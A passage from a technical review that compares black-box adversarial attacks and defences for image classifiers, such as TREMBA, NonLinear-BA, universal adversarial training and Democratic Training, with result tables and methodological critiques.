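where J is the linear projection and α is a positive constant. The last term only shortens the step Ju. All the queries use vectors u of the same length δ, so f′ gives exactly the same queries as the linear projection with a slightly smaller step, and an attacker could get the same improvement by reducing δ. A second construction bends the surface towards the true gradient, which is what the attacker is trying to find.

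Li, Li and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, CelebA (photographs of faces), CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with 50 pairs of images per dataset and up to about 20,000 queries. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 and MNIST images to 224 by 224 pixels. The autoencoder and the variational autoencoder were the most consistent of the three networks. Both clearly beat HSJA on every dataset and beat QEBA in many but not all cases.

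The GAN's results varied much more. On CelebA, where the network only had to detect whether a mouth was slightly open, the GAN reached a mean squared error of 0.0001 within a few hundred queries. The other projections needed more than 1,000 and HSJA more than 10,000. The next table shows the attacks' progress on one pair of faces, with the mean squared error in units of 0.001.

| Search space | 135 queries | 252 queries | 603 queries |
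|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels (HSJA) | 22.4 | 14.0 | 7.2 |
| Spatial | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| Frequency | 11.0 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| PCA | 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Autoencoder | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.85 |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.4 | 2.3 | 0.54 |
| GAN | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

On datasets with more complex gradients, the GAN stopped making progress after relatively few queries. Li, Li and colleagues suspect that GAN training is unstable, but a small latent space could also explain the early stop. The latent spaces of the two autoencoders have 9,408 dimensions, the same as the PCA subspace. The paper doesn't give the GAN's latent dimension, but GANs of this type often use about 100. A small space would give good estimates from few queries and then reach its ceiling ρ, which would be high for a simple two-class task and low for ImageNet.

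The comparison with PCA also doesn't isolate the effect of representing a curved surface. A decoder trained on gradients tends to produce common directions more often than rare ones, while the PCA baseline samples all its components equally, and this difference in weighting could explain the autoencoders' modest advantage. A fairer linear baseline would multiply each component by its singular value.

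Li, Li and colleagues also used projections trained on ImageNet gradients to attack Face++, a commercial service that judges whether two photographs show the same person. All six projections beat HSJA over about 2,500 queries. The nonlinear ones made faster progress at first but ended with slightly larger perturbations than the linear ones.

### Searching the latent space of a trained attack

PCA and the decoders in NonLinear-BA learn what gradients look like. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, instead trained a generator to fool surrogate models and then searched its latent space. Their method, TREMBA, is a score-based attack. An encoder E turns an image x into a latent vector z, and a decoder D turns z into the perturbation

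ε · tanh(D(z)),

which always stays within the L-infinity budget ε. For 224-by-224 images, the published architecture gives z 1,568 numbers.

The training loss has the same form as Hayes and Danezis's, but with a margin κ of 200 instead of 0, so the generator keeps strengthening a perturbation long after it fools the surrogates. For ImageNet, the surrogates were VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet.

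To attack a new network, TREMBA starts from z = E(x) and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw 20 random points ν₁, …, ν₂₀ near z, with standard deviation σ.
2. Decode each point, add the resulting perturbation to the image, and query the target to get a loss ℓ_k, which is low when the attack is succeeding.
3. Move z by −(η/20σ²) Σ ℓ_k(ν_k − z), where η is the step size. This moves z away from the points with high losses and towards those with low losses.

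Huang and Zhang compared TREMBA with attacks that search other spaces. NES uses the same random search as TREMBA, but on the pixels. Trans-NES starts the NES search from a perturbation computed on the surrogates. Trans-P-RGF also starts from such a perturbation and uses the surrogates' gradients to guide its random directions, a technique from *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019). AutoZOOM searches the latent space of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct photographs.

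The table gives averages over four ImageNet networks with a budget of about 8/255. The target class for the targeted attacks was "tench", a kind of fish. The query counts include a penalty for failures, based on the limit of 50,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Targeted success | Queries, targeted | Queries, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 96% | 12,400 | 1,070 |
| AutoZOOM | 28% | 39,300 | 4,430 |
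| Trans-NES (PGD start) | 97% | 8,400 | 710 |
| Trans-P-RGF | 94% | 6,500 | 460 |
| TREMBA | 98% | 1,100 | 130 |

A low-dimensional latent space can make an attack harder if it contains the wrong patterns. AutoZOOM did much worse than searching all the pixels, and its success rate in untargeted attacks fell from about 95% to between 64% and 72% when Huang and Zhang reduced its latent space to 512 numbers. TREMBA's advantage therefore doesn't come from low dimension alone. Its perturbations for "tench" contain patterns like fish scales, much as the targeted universal perturbations of Park, Wei and colleagues contained parts of animals.

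Some of TREMBA's advantage comes from its starting point rather than the search. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, its untargeted attacks averaged 8 to 27 queries, depending on the network. One round of the search takes 20 queries, so on the two networks with an average of 8, the first query must have succeeded on most images. An ordinary transfer attack with the generator would have fooled the network on those images without any search. The same applies to the test on Google's image recognition service, where TREMBA succeeded on nine of ten images with an average of eight queries.

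The targeted attacks are better evidence that the latent space helps, because they averaged 850 to 1,210 queries, which implies dozens of search rounds for many images. Huang and Zhang did not test a pixel search starting from TREMBA's first perturbation, which would separate the benefit of the starting point from that of the latent space.

TREMBA also did best against two adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet it succeeded on 50% of images, compared with 39% for AutoZOOM and 34% or less for the others. But its surrogate network had a closely related defence, so the attacker needed to know roughly which defence the target used. TREMBA also needs a new generator for each target class.

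### The low-rank attack of 2026

The query-based attack of Liu and colleagues is similar to NonLinear-BA. It is motivated by two kinds of low rank: the small number of class-score gradients at each step, and the decaying singular values of a perturbation's colour channels. Its "low-rank subspace" is the set of outputs of a nonlinear decoder with a small latent space. The attack enforces neither kind of low rank, so this set may contain perturbations of full matrix rank.

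To build this space, Liu and colleagues computed gradients for 9,000 images on DenseNet-121. They multiplied each gradient by an attribution map, which marks the parts of the image that matter most to the network's decision. They then trained an autoencoder to reconstruct both the original and the masked gradients. During the attack, its decoder turns random latent vectors into the directions that an existing attack uses for its queries.

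The next table gives the median L2 length of untargeted perturbations, on a 0–1 pixel scale, for three boundary-based attacks. In each cell, the first number is for the original attack and the second is for the version with the decoder.

| Target | HSJA | Sign-Opt | RamBoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 → 1.07 | 5.57 → 1.71 | 1.88 → 1.10 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 → 1.40 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 2.05 → 1.32 |
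| ResNet-50, birds | 2.64 → 0.82 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 2.53 → 1.04 |
| ResNet-34, cars | 2.94 → 2.51 | 3.09 → 2.23 | 2.73 → 1.79 |

The decoder helped every attack on every target, most of all on bird photographs. There, HSJA needed about 10,000 queries to reduce the network's accuracy to 66% under an L2 budget of 2, but fewer than 1,000 with the decoder. The decoder also reduced the median perturbation of a score-based attack, the bandit method of *Prior Convictions* (2018), from 10.55 to 4.00 on ImageNet.

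The choice of training images for the decoder made little difference. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, plain HSJA's median perturbation was 1.81. It fell to 0.58 with a decoder trained on ImageNet gradients and to 0.75 with one trained on gradients for photographs of faces. Even with only 1,000 ImageNet images, it fell to 0.72. Changing the surrogate also had a small effect. Against the vision transformer, three surrogates gave medians between 1.24 and 1.43, compared with 1.63 for plain HSJA.

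If gradients for faces help to attack a bird classifier, the decoder has probably learned general properties of image gradients, such as smoothness, more than the weaknesses of a particular network. Low-frequency noise might then give much of the same benefit without training, as it did in QEBA. Liu and colleagues did not test this or compare their attack with QEBA, NonLinear-BA or TREMBA.

They compared the autoencoder with PCA, which performed about as badly as the original attack. But the comparison was unfair to PCA, because they extracted 9,024 components from 9,000 gradients, which span at most 9,000 dimensions. PCA therefore kept every direction in the data, along with at least 24 arbitrary ones, and the attack weighted them all equally. The result shows that an unselective linear space is of little use, but it doesn't show that gradients need a nonlinear model.

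The results on defended networks also need careful interpretation. For a bird classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, the decoder reduced HSJA's median perturbation from 2.95 to 0.88. The undefended network's figures were 2.64 and 0.82, so the defence had barely worked even without the decoder. The gains were smaller on two ImageNet networks with published adversarially trained weights, where accuracy under attack fell from 58% to 47% on one and from 76% to about 59% on the other.

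### Separating the space from how it was built

In these experiments, the difficulty of the search varied more clearly with what the networks learned from than with whether the space was linear. An autoencoder trained on photographs made the search harder than using all the pixels, while autoencoders trained on gradients made it easier. TREMBA's generator, trained to fool surrogates, gave the largest savings over pixel search in targeted attacks. However, TREMBA had the advantage of using scores, so its query counts are not comparable with those of the boundary-based attacks.

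For linear spaces, QEBA supports the claim that gradients lie disproportionately in a small part of pixel space. It doesn't show that PCA finds a better part than a simple preference for smooth patterns does. The evidence for nonlinear spaces comes mainly from NonLinear-BA, because it compared PCA and autoencoders using the same gradients and number of dimensions. The autoencoders did better only some of the time.

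Dimension remains a serious confound for the GAN and TREMBA. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of gradient estimation has an optimal scale, and reports that attacking at that scale significantly improves efficiency. Comparing two families at a single size each may therefore show only which one was nearer its optimum. A more informative experiment would vary the dimension of both and weight the principal components by their singular values.

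The surrogates also often came from the same architecture family as the targets. QEBA and NonLinear-BA used ResNet-50 among the surrogates for ResNet-18, and TREMBA used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to attack VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The tests on commercial services and the small effect of changing surrogates in 2026 suggest that this similarity isn't essential, but neither measures how much it helped.

Most of the targets are convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2019. The main exception is the vision transformer in the 2026 experiments. The decoder shortened HSJA's perturbations by about a third on the transformer and by about two thirds on the ResNet-50 trained on birds.

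## Training classifiers on learned perturbations

A defender can use a model of the perturbation set to generate training images, which was one of Mopuri and colleagues' reasons for building NAG. Training on these images also tests how well the model covers the set. If the model's samples represented the whole set, a classifier trained to withstand them should also withstand perturbations from a new attack.

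The result of this test can be hard to interpret. A successful new attack may exploit a gap in the model or a weakness that training created, as in Hayes and Danezis's retraining experiment. A failed attack is also ambiguous, because a classifier can become robust to perturbations it was not trained on. The attack must be computed against the trained classifier, since perturbations computed for the old one are a poor test of the new one's weaknesses.

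### A fixed pool of ten perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and then trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding a random perturbation from this pool to about half of the images. When they ran their algorithm again on the retrained network, with an L-infinity budget of 10, the new perturbation fooled it on 76.2% of validation images, compared with 93.7% for the original network. A second round, with ten new perturbations computed for the retrained network, raised the fooling rate to 80.0%. Further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

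A pool of ten perturbations is small for training a classifier, because ten vectors span at most ten dimensions, while random vectors from a 100-dimensional subspace fooled CaffeNet far more often than noise did. A network could become robust to ten fixed patterns and remain vulnerable to shifted copies of them.

But if the size of the pool were the only problem, the second round should have helped. Either the network lost its resistance to the first pool while training on the second, or retraining made it vulnerable to attack in new directions. Testing the second-round network on the first pool would help distinguish these explanations.

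The training perturbations were also weaker than the one used in the test. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled each perturbation to the smallest size that changed the image's label, because they found that this reduced overfitting. The network therefore trained mostly on images just past a decision boundary, but the new test perturbation could use the full budget.

### Recomputing the perturbation during training

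Shafahi and colleagues replaced the pool with a single perturbation δ that changes throughout training. Their method, universal adversarial training, solves

min over w of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/N) Σ L(w, xᵢ + δ),

where w stands for the network's weights. Each training step uses one small batch of images:

1. Add the current δ to every image and take a gradient step on w to lower the average loss.
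2. Compute the average gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and add ε times its sign to δ.
3. Clip δ to the budget.

Ordinary adversarial training computes a new perturbation for each image over several gradient steps. Here one step per batch is enough, because δ carries over from one batch to the next. The step is as large as the budget, so two steps in the opposite direction fully reverse a pixel's perturbation. The network can therefore be trained on many different patterns over the 80,000 steps of the CIFAR-10 experiment, each adapted to its current weights.

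The method takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version computes the gradients for w and δ in the same backward pass, which removes nearly all of the extra time. Shafahi and colleagues then attacked the trained networks with newly computed perturbations. The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network under an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | New universal perturbation | PGD on each image |
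|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM perturbations | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD perturbations | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal, sign steps | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Universal, Adam steps | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.6% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% | – |

After universal training, a new universal perturbation lowers the network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The 2016 iterative algorithm lowers it even less, to 93.3%. Training may have changed the network so much that U became nearly empty, so these results don't mean that δ passed through every part of the original set U.

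The protection does not extend to S(x), the perturbations that fool the network on a particular image. But a network robust to every perturbation of each image is also robust to universal perturbations of the same size, so PGD training protects against both, though it lowers accuracy on clean images by eight points. The two universal methods perform almost equally against universal perturbations but very differently against PGD, so robustness to universal perturbations is a poor predictor of robustness to the rest of S(x).

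On ImageNet, a universally trained AlexNet kept 42.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary one, though its accuracy on clean images fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that needs less compute kept only 28.3%. These results are much better than those from the pool of ten, but AlexNet trained against perturbations for 90 passes through the data, while VGG-F trained for only five passes per round. The experiments also predate stronger attacks such as the DM-UAP method of Zhang and colleagues.

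*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a later variant that trains on perturbations tailored to each category. The rationale is that a universal perturbation also contains patterns meant for other categories, and training on these causes additional errors. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the variant reportedly gives better accuracy against universal perturbations with less training computation.

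Universal training can also help an attacker. When Shafahi and colleagues used a universally trained network as the surrogate for PGD, the perturbations reduced the accuracy of four other networks to 35% on average. With other surrogates, their average accuracy was between 57% and 75%.

### A network that removes perturbations

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, left the classifier unchanged and placed a second network, called a perturbation rectifying network, in front of it. This network is trained on clean and perturbed images to correct images so that the classifier gives them the same labels as the clean originals. A separate detector examines the rectifying network's changes, and the classifier receives the corrected image only if the detector finds a perturbation.

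Akhtar and colleagues wanted hundreds of training perturbations, but the 2016 algorithm was too slow to compute that many. They computed 20 for each norm and added synthetic ones to reach 250. To make a synthetic perturbation for the L-infinity budget, they started from zero and repeatedly added a randomly chosen real perturbation, scaled to a small random positive length. They stopped when the sum reached the budget, and kept the sum if its L2 length was at least the average for the real perturbations.

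The result is a cone, the set of all positive combinations of 20 vectors. Unlike a linear subspace, it excludes their negatives, but it still has at most 20 dimensions, however many samples one draws from it. The synthetic perturbations generally fooled the classifier less often than the real ones. Even so, the rectifying network performed better when trained on both than on the real ones alone.

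Akhtar and colleagues tested the defence on five further perturbations from the 2016 algorithm, which were nearly perpendicular to those used in training. They measured the defence rate, which is the defended classifier's accuracy on a mixture of clean and perturbed images divided by its accuracy on clean images. The highest rate was 97.5%, on GoogLeNet. Even an undefended network would score roughly 60%, because half of the images are clean. A defence trained on GoogLeNet's perturbations scored only 74% to 82% against those computed for CaffeNet and VGG-F.

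*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) provides a stricter test of coverage. Its attack, GD-UAP, optimizes a perturbation to activate a network's layers as strongly as possible, with or without sample images. The table gives fooling rates on GoogLeNet with and without the rectifying network.

| Perturbation | No defence | Rectifying network |
|---|---|---|
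| 2016 iterative algorithm | 78.5% | 21.4% |
| GD-UAP, using photographs | 83.5% | 52.5% |
| GD-UAP, using random noise | 71.4% | 46.6% |
| GD-UAP, using no data | 58.6% | 31.3% |

The defence reduces the fooling rate by nearly three quarters for perturbations from the algorithm that supplied its training data, but by less than half for those from GD-UAP. The training perturbations therefore represent that algorithm's output better than they represent U. None of these perturbations was designed to defeat the defence. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the rectifying network can compute gradients through it and the classifier together. They recommend keeping the network secret, and add that their detector would find stronger perturbations more easily.

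### A distribution of perturbations for each image

Training on the output of one attack can also fail when perturbations differ from image to image. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM perturbations. The network labelled 79.9% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.1% under PGD with the same perturbation budget.

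Their remedy is to learn a probability distribution p over the perturbations of each image, and to train the classifier on samples from it. The distribution maximises

E[L(x + δ)] + λH(p),

where the expectation is over perturbations δ drawn from p, and H(p) is the entropy, which is higher for more spread-out distributions. The classifier's weights are then adjusted to lower the expected loss.

Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its weight on the most damaging perturbation, because an average can't exceed the maximum. The method would then reduce to ordinary adversarial training. A generator can collapse in the same way if its loss doesn't reward variety. With the entropy term and no restriction on the form of p, the best distribution gives each allowed perturbation a density proportional to exp(L(x + δ)/λ). A larger λ spreads the samples more evenly, so less damaging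 perturbations appear more often.

Dong and colleagues tried three ways to represent the distribution:

- The explicit version sets δ = ε · tanh(u), where each entry of u has its own normal distribution. It optimises the means and standard deviations separately for each image, which takes about five times as long as PGD training.
- The amortised version trains a generator to output those means and standard deviations from the image.
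- The implicit version trains a generator that takes the image and random noise and outputs δ directly, so the distribution can have a more complex shape.

The average L2 distance between samples was 1.95 for the explicit version and 1.56 for repeated PGD runs from random starting points. This is limited evidence of coverage, because the explicit version adds independent noise to each pixel around one central pattern, which increases the distances without adding a second pattern.

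The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 under several attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9% | 48.3% |
| Explicit distribution | 86.9% | 50.6% |
| Amortised distribution | 87.8% | 50.0% |
| Implicit distribution | 88.0% | 49.8% |

These attacks target the finished networks, so they are a fair test. Learning a distribution helps a little, but the most flexible distribution did no better than the simplest. Dong and colleagues suspect this is because a generator lacks the capacity to learn suitable perturbations for every image. The advantage over PGD training shrank when they used better training settings from later work. With those settings, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 54.2% for PGD training and 54.4% to 55.0% for the three distributions.

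### Formal criteria for a learned set

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, defines what it means to cover a set, which none of these methods does. Its sets contain changes that a classifier should ignore rather than perturbations that fool it. The data are pairs of images, an original x and a changed version x̃, such as the same photograph in fog.

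Wong and Kolter model the pairs with a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder takes both images and outputs a distribution over latent vectors z. A second network, the prior, predicts a distribution over z from x alone. A decoder g(z, x) reconstructs x̃. Training lowers the reconstruction error and brings the two distributions closer. The learned set S(x) contains every output g(z, x) with z within ε of the prior's centre, measured in the prior's standard deviations.

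They propose two criteria for a good learned set:

- Necessary subset: for a real changed image x̃, the set contains some image within a small distance δ of it.
- Sufficient likelihood: when z comes from the prior, restricted to the allowed region, the average probability density that the model gives to x̃ is at least some chosen value.

The first criterion checks whether the set omits x̃, by searching the latent region for the output closest to it. The second checks whether random samples come close to x̃, because a set may contain a good match that sampling almost never reaches. Wong and Kolter prove that a sufficiently well-trained autoencoder satisfies both, although the bound for the second is weaker by an exponential factor.

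Neither criterion penalises a set for being too large. The set of all images, for example, would satisfy the first perfectly. Wong and Kolter also report the largest distance between x̃ and any member of the learned set, but they do not prove a bound on it, because a function that is small on average can still be arbitrarily large at some points. For defence, they prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small.

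They tested the approach on MNIST with two kinds of perturbation whose true sets are known. For rotated, rescaled and shifted digits, the mean squared error was 0.11 for the closest member of the learned set and 0.54 for a random member. For noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, the error was 0.25 or 0.27 for the closest member, depending on the architecture, and 0.32 for a random one.

The second result is weaker than the reported errors suggest. Those errors make sense only if the images were rescaled, and under the usual scaling for MNIST, uniform noise of up to 0.3 has a mean square of about 0.32. Returning the original digit unchanged would then do as well as a random member of the set, and the closest member would recover only about a fifth of the noise. A few numbers can describe a rotation, a scale and a position, but the noise varies independently in all 784 pixels. The set S(x) of perturbations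 that fool a classifier is also a full-dimensional region of pixel space, so this type of model may have the same difficulty with it.

Wong and Kolter also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on a set learned from 12 types of blur, weather and digital corruption. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy. The new corruptions are three types absent from the training data, and the last column gives accuracy under an attack that searches the learned set for the most damaging image.

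| Training | Clean | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case in learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| On worst cases from the set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

The last column measures robustness to the model's own outputs, so it can't show which perturbations the model misses. The new corruptions test coverage better. On these, both kinds of training on the learned set beat training on the corrupted images by about five points.

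One could apply the same method to adversarial perturbations by taking the pairs from an attack. The learned set would then reflect that attack, and the pairs would become outdated as the classifier trained.

### Training on low-entropy images

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) avoids computing universal perturbations. The method applies a softmax to a hidden layer's activations, converting them to positive numbers that sum to 1, and computes the entropy of the result, which is low when a few units dominate. Targeted universal perturbations lowered the entropy markedly in deep layers, which suggests that a few strong features from the perturbation override those of the photograph.

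Democratic Training fine-tunes an existing network on at most 5% of its training data. For each clean image, it takes gradient steps on the pixels to lower the entropy of a deep layer, within a perturbation budget. It then trains the network to label both the clean image and the altered one correctly. The defender doesn't need to know which wrong label an attacker wants.

Across seven networks, Democratic Training reduced the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points. Those perturbations were computed before fine-tuning. When Sun and colleagues reran the same attack on six of the fine-tuned networks, the new perturbations succeeded on 23.6% of images on average, ranging from 5.8% to 40.9%. The defence therefore makes such perturbations harder to find but does not eliminate them.

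The targeted success rate also understates the remaining damage, because a perturbation can fail to produce the target label and still cause an error. Under the new perturbations, the six networks labelled 48.6% of images correctly, about 30 points below their accuracy on clean images.

In another test, the attacker knew about the entropy measure and tried to keep the entropy high while pushing images towards the target label. On a ResNet50, these perturbations succeeded on 57% to 78% of images before the defence and on at most 0.1% after it. But the attacker seems to have computed them on the original network. A stronger test would give the attacker the fine-tuned weights while still letting the attack control the entropy.
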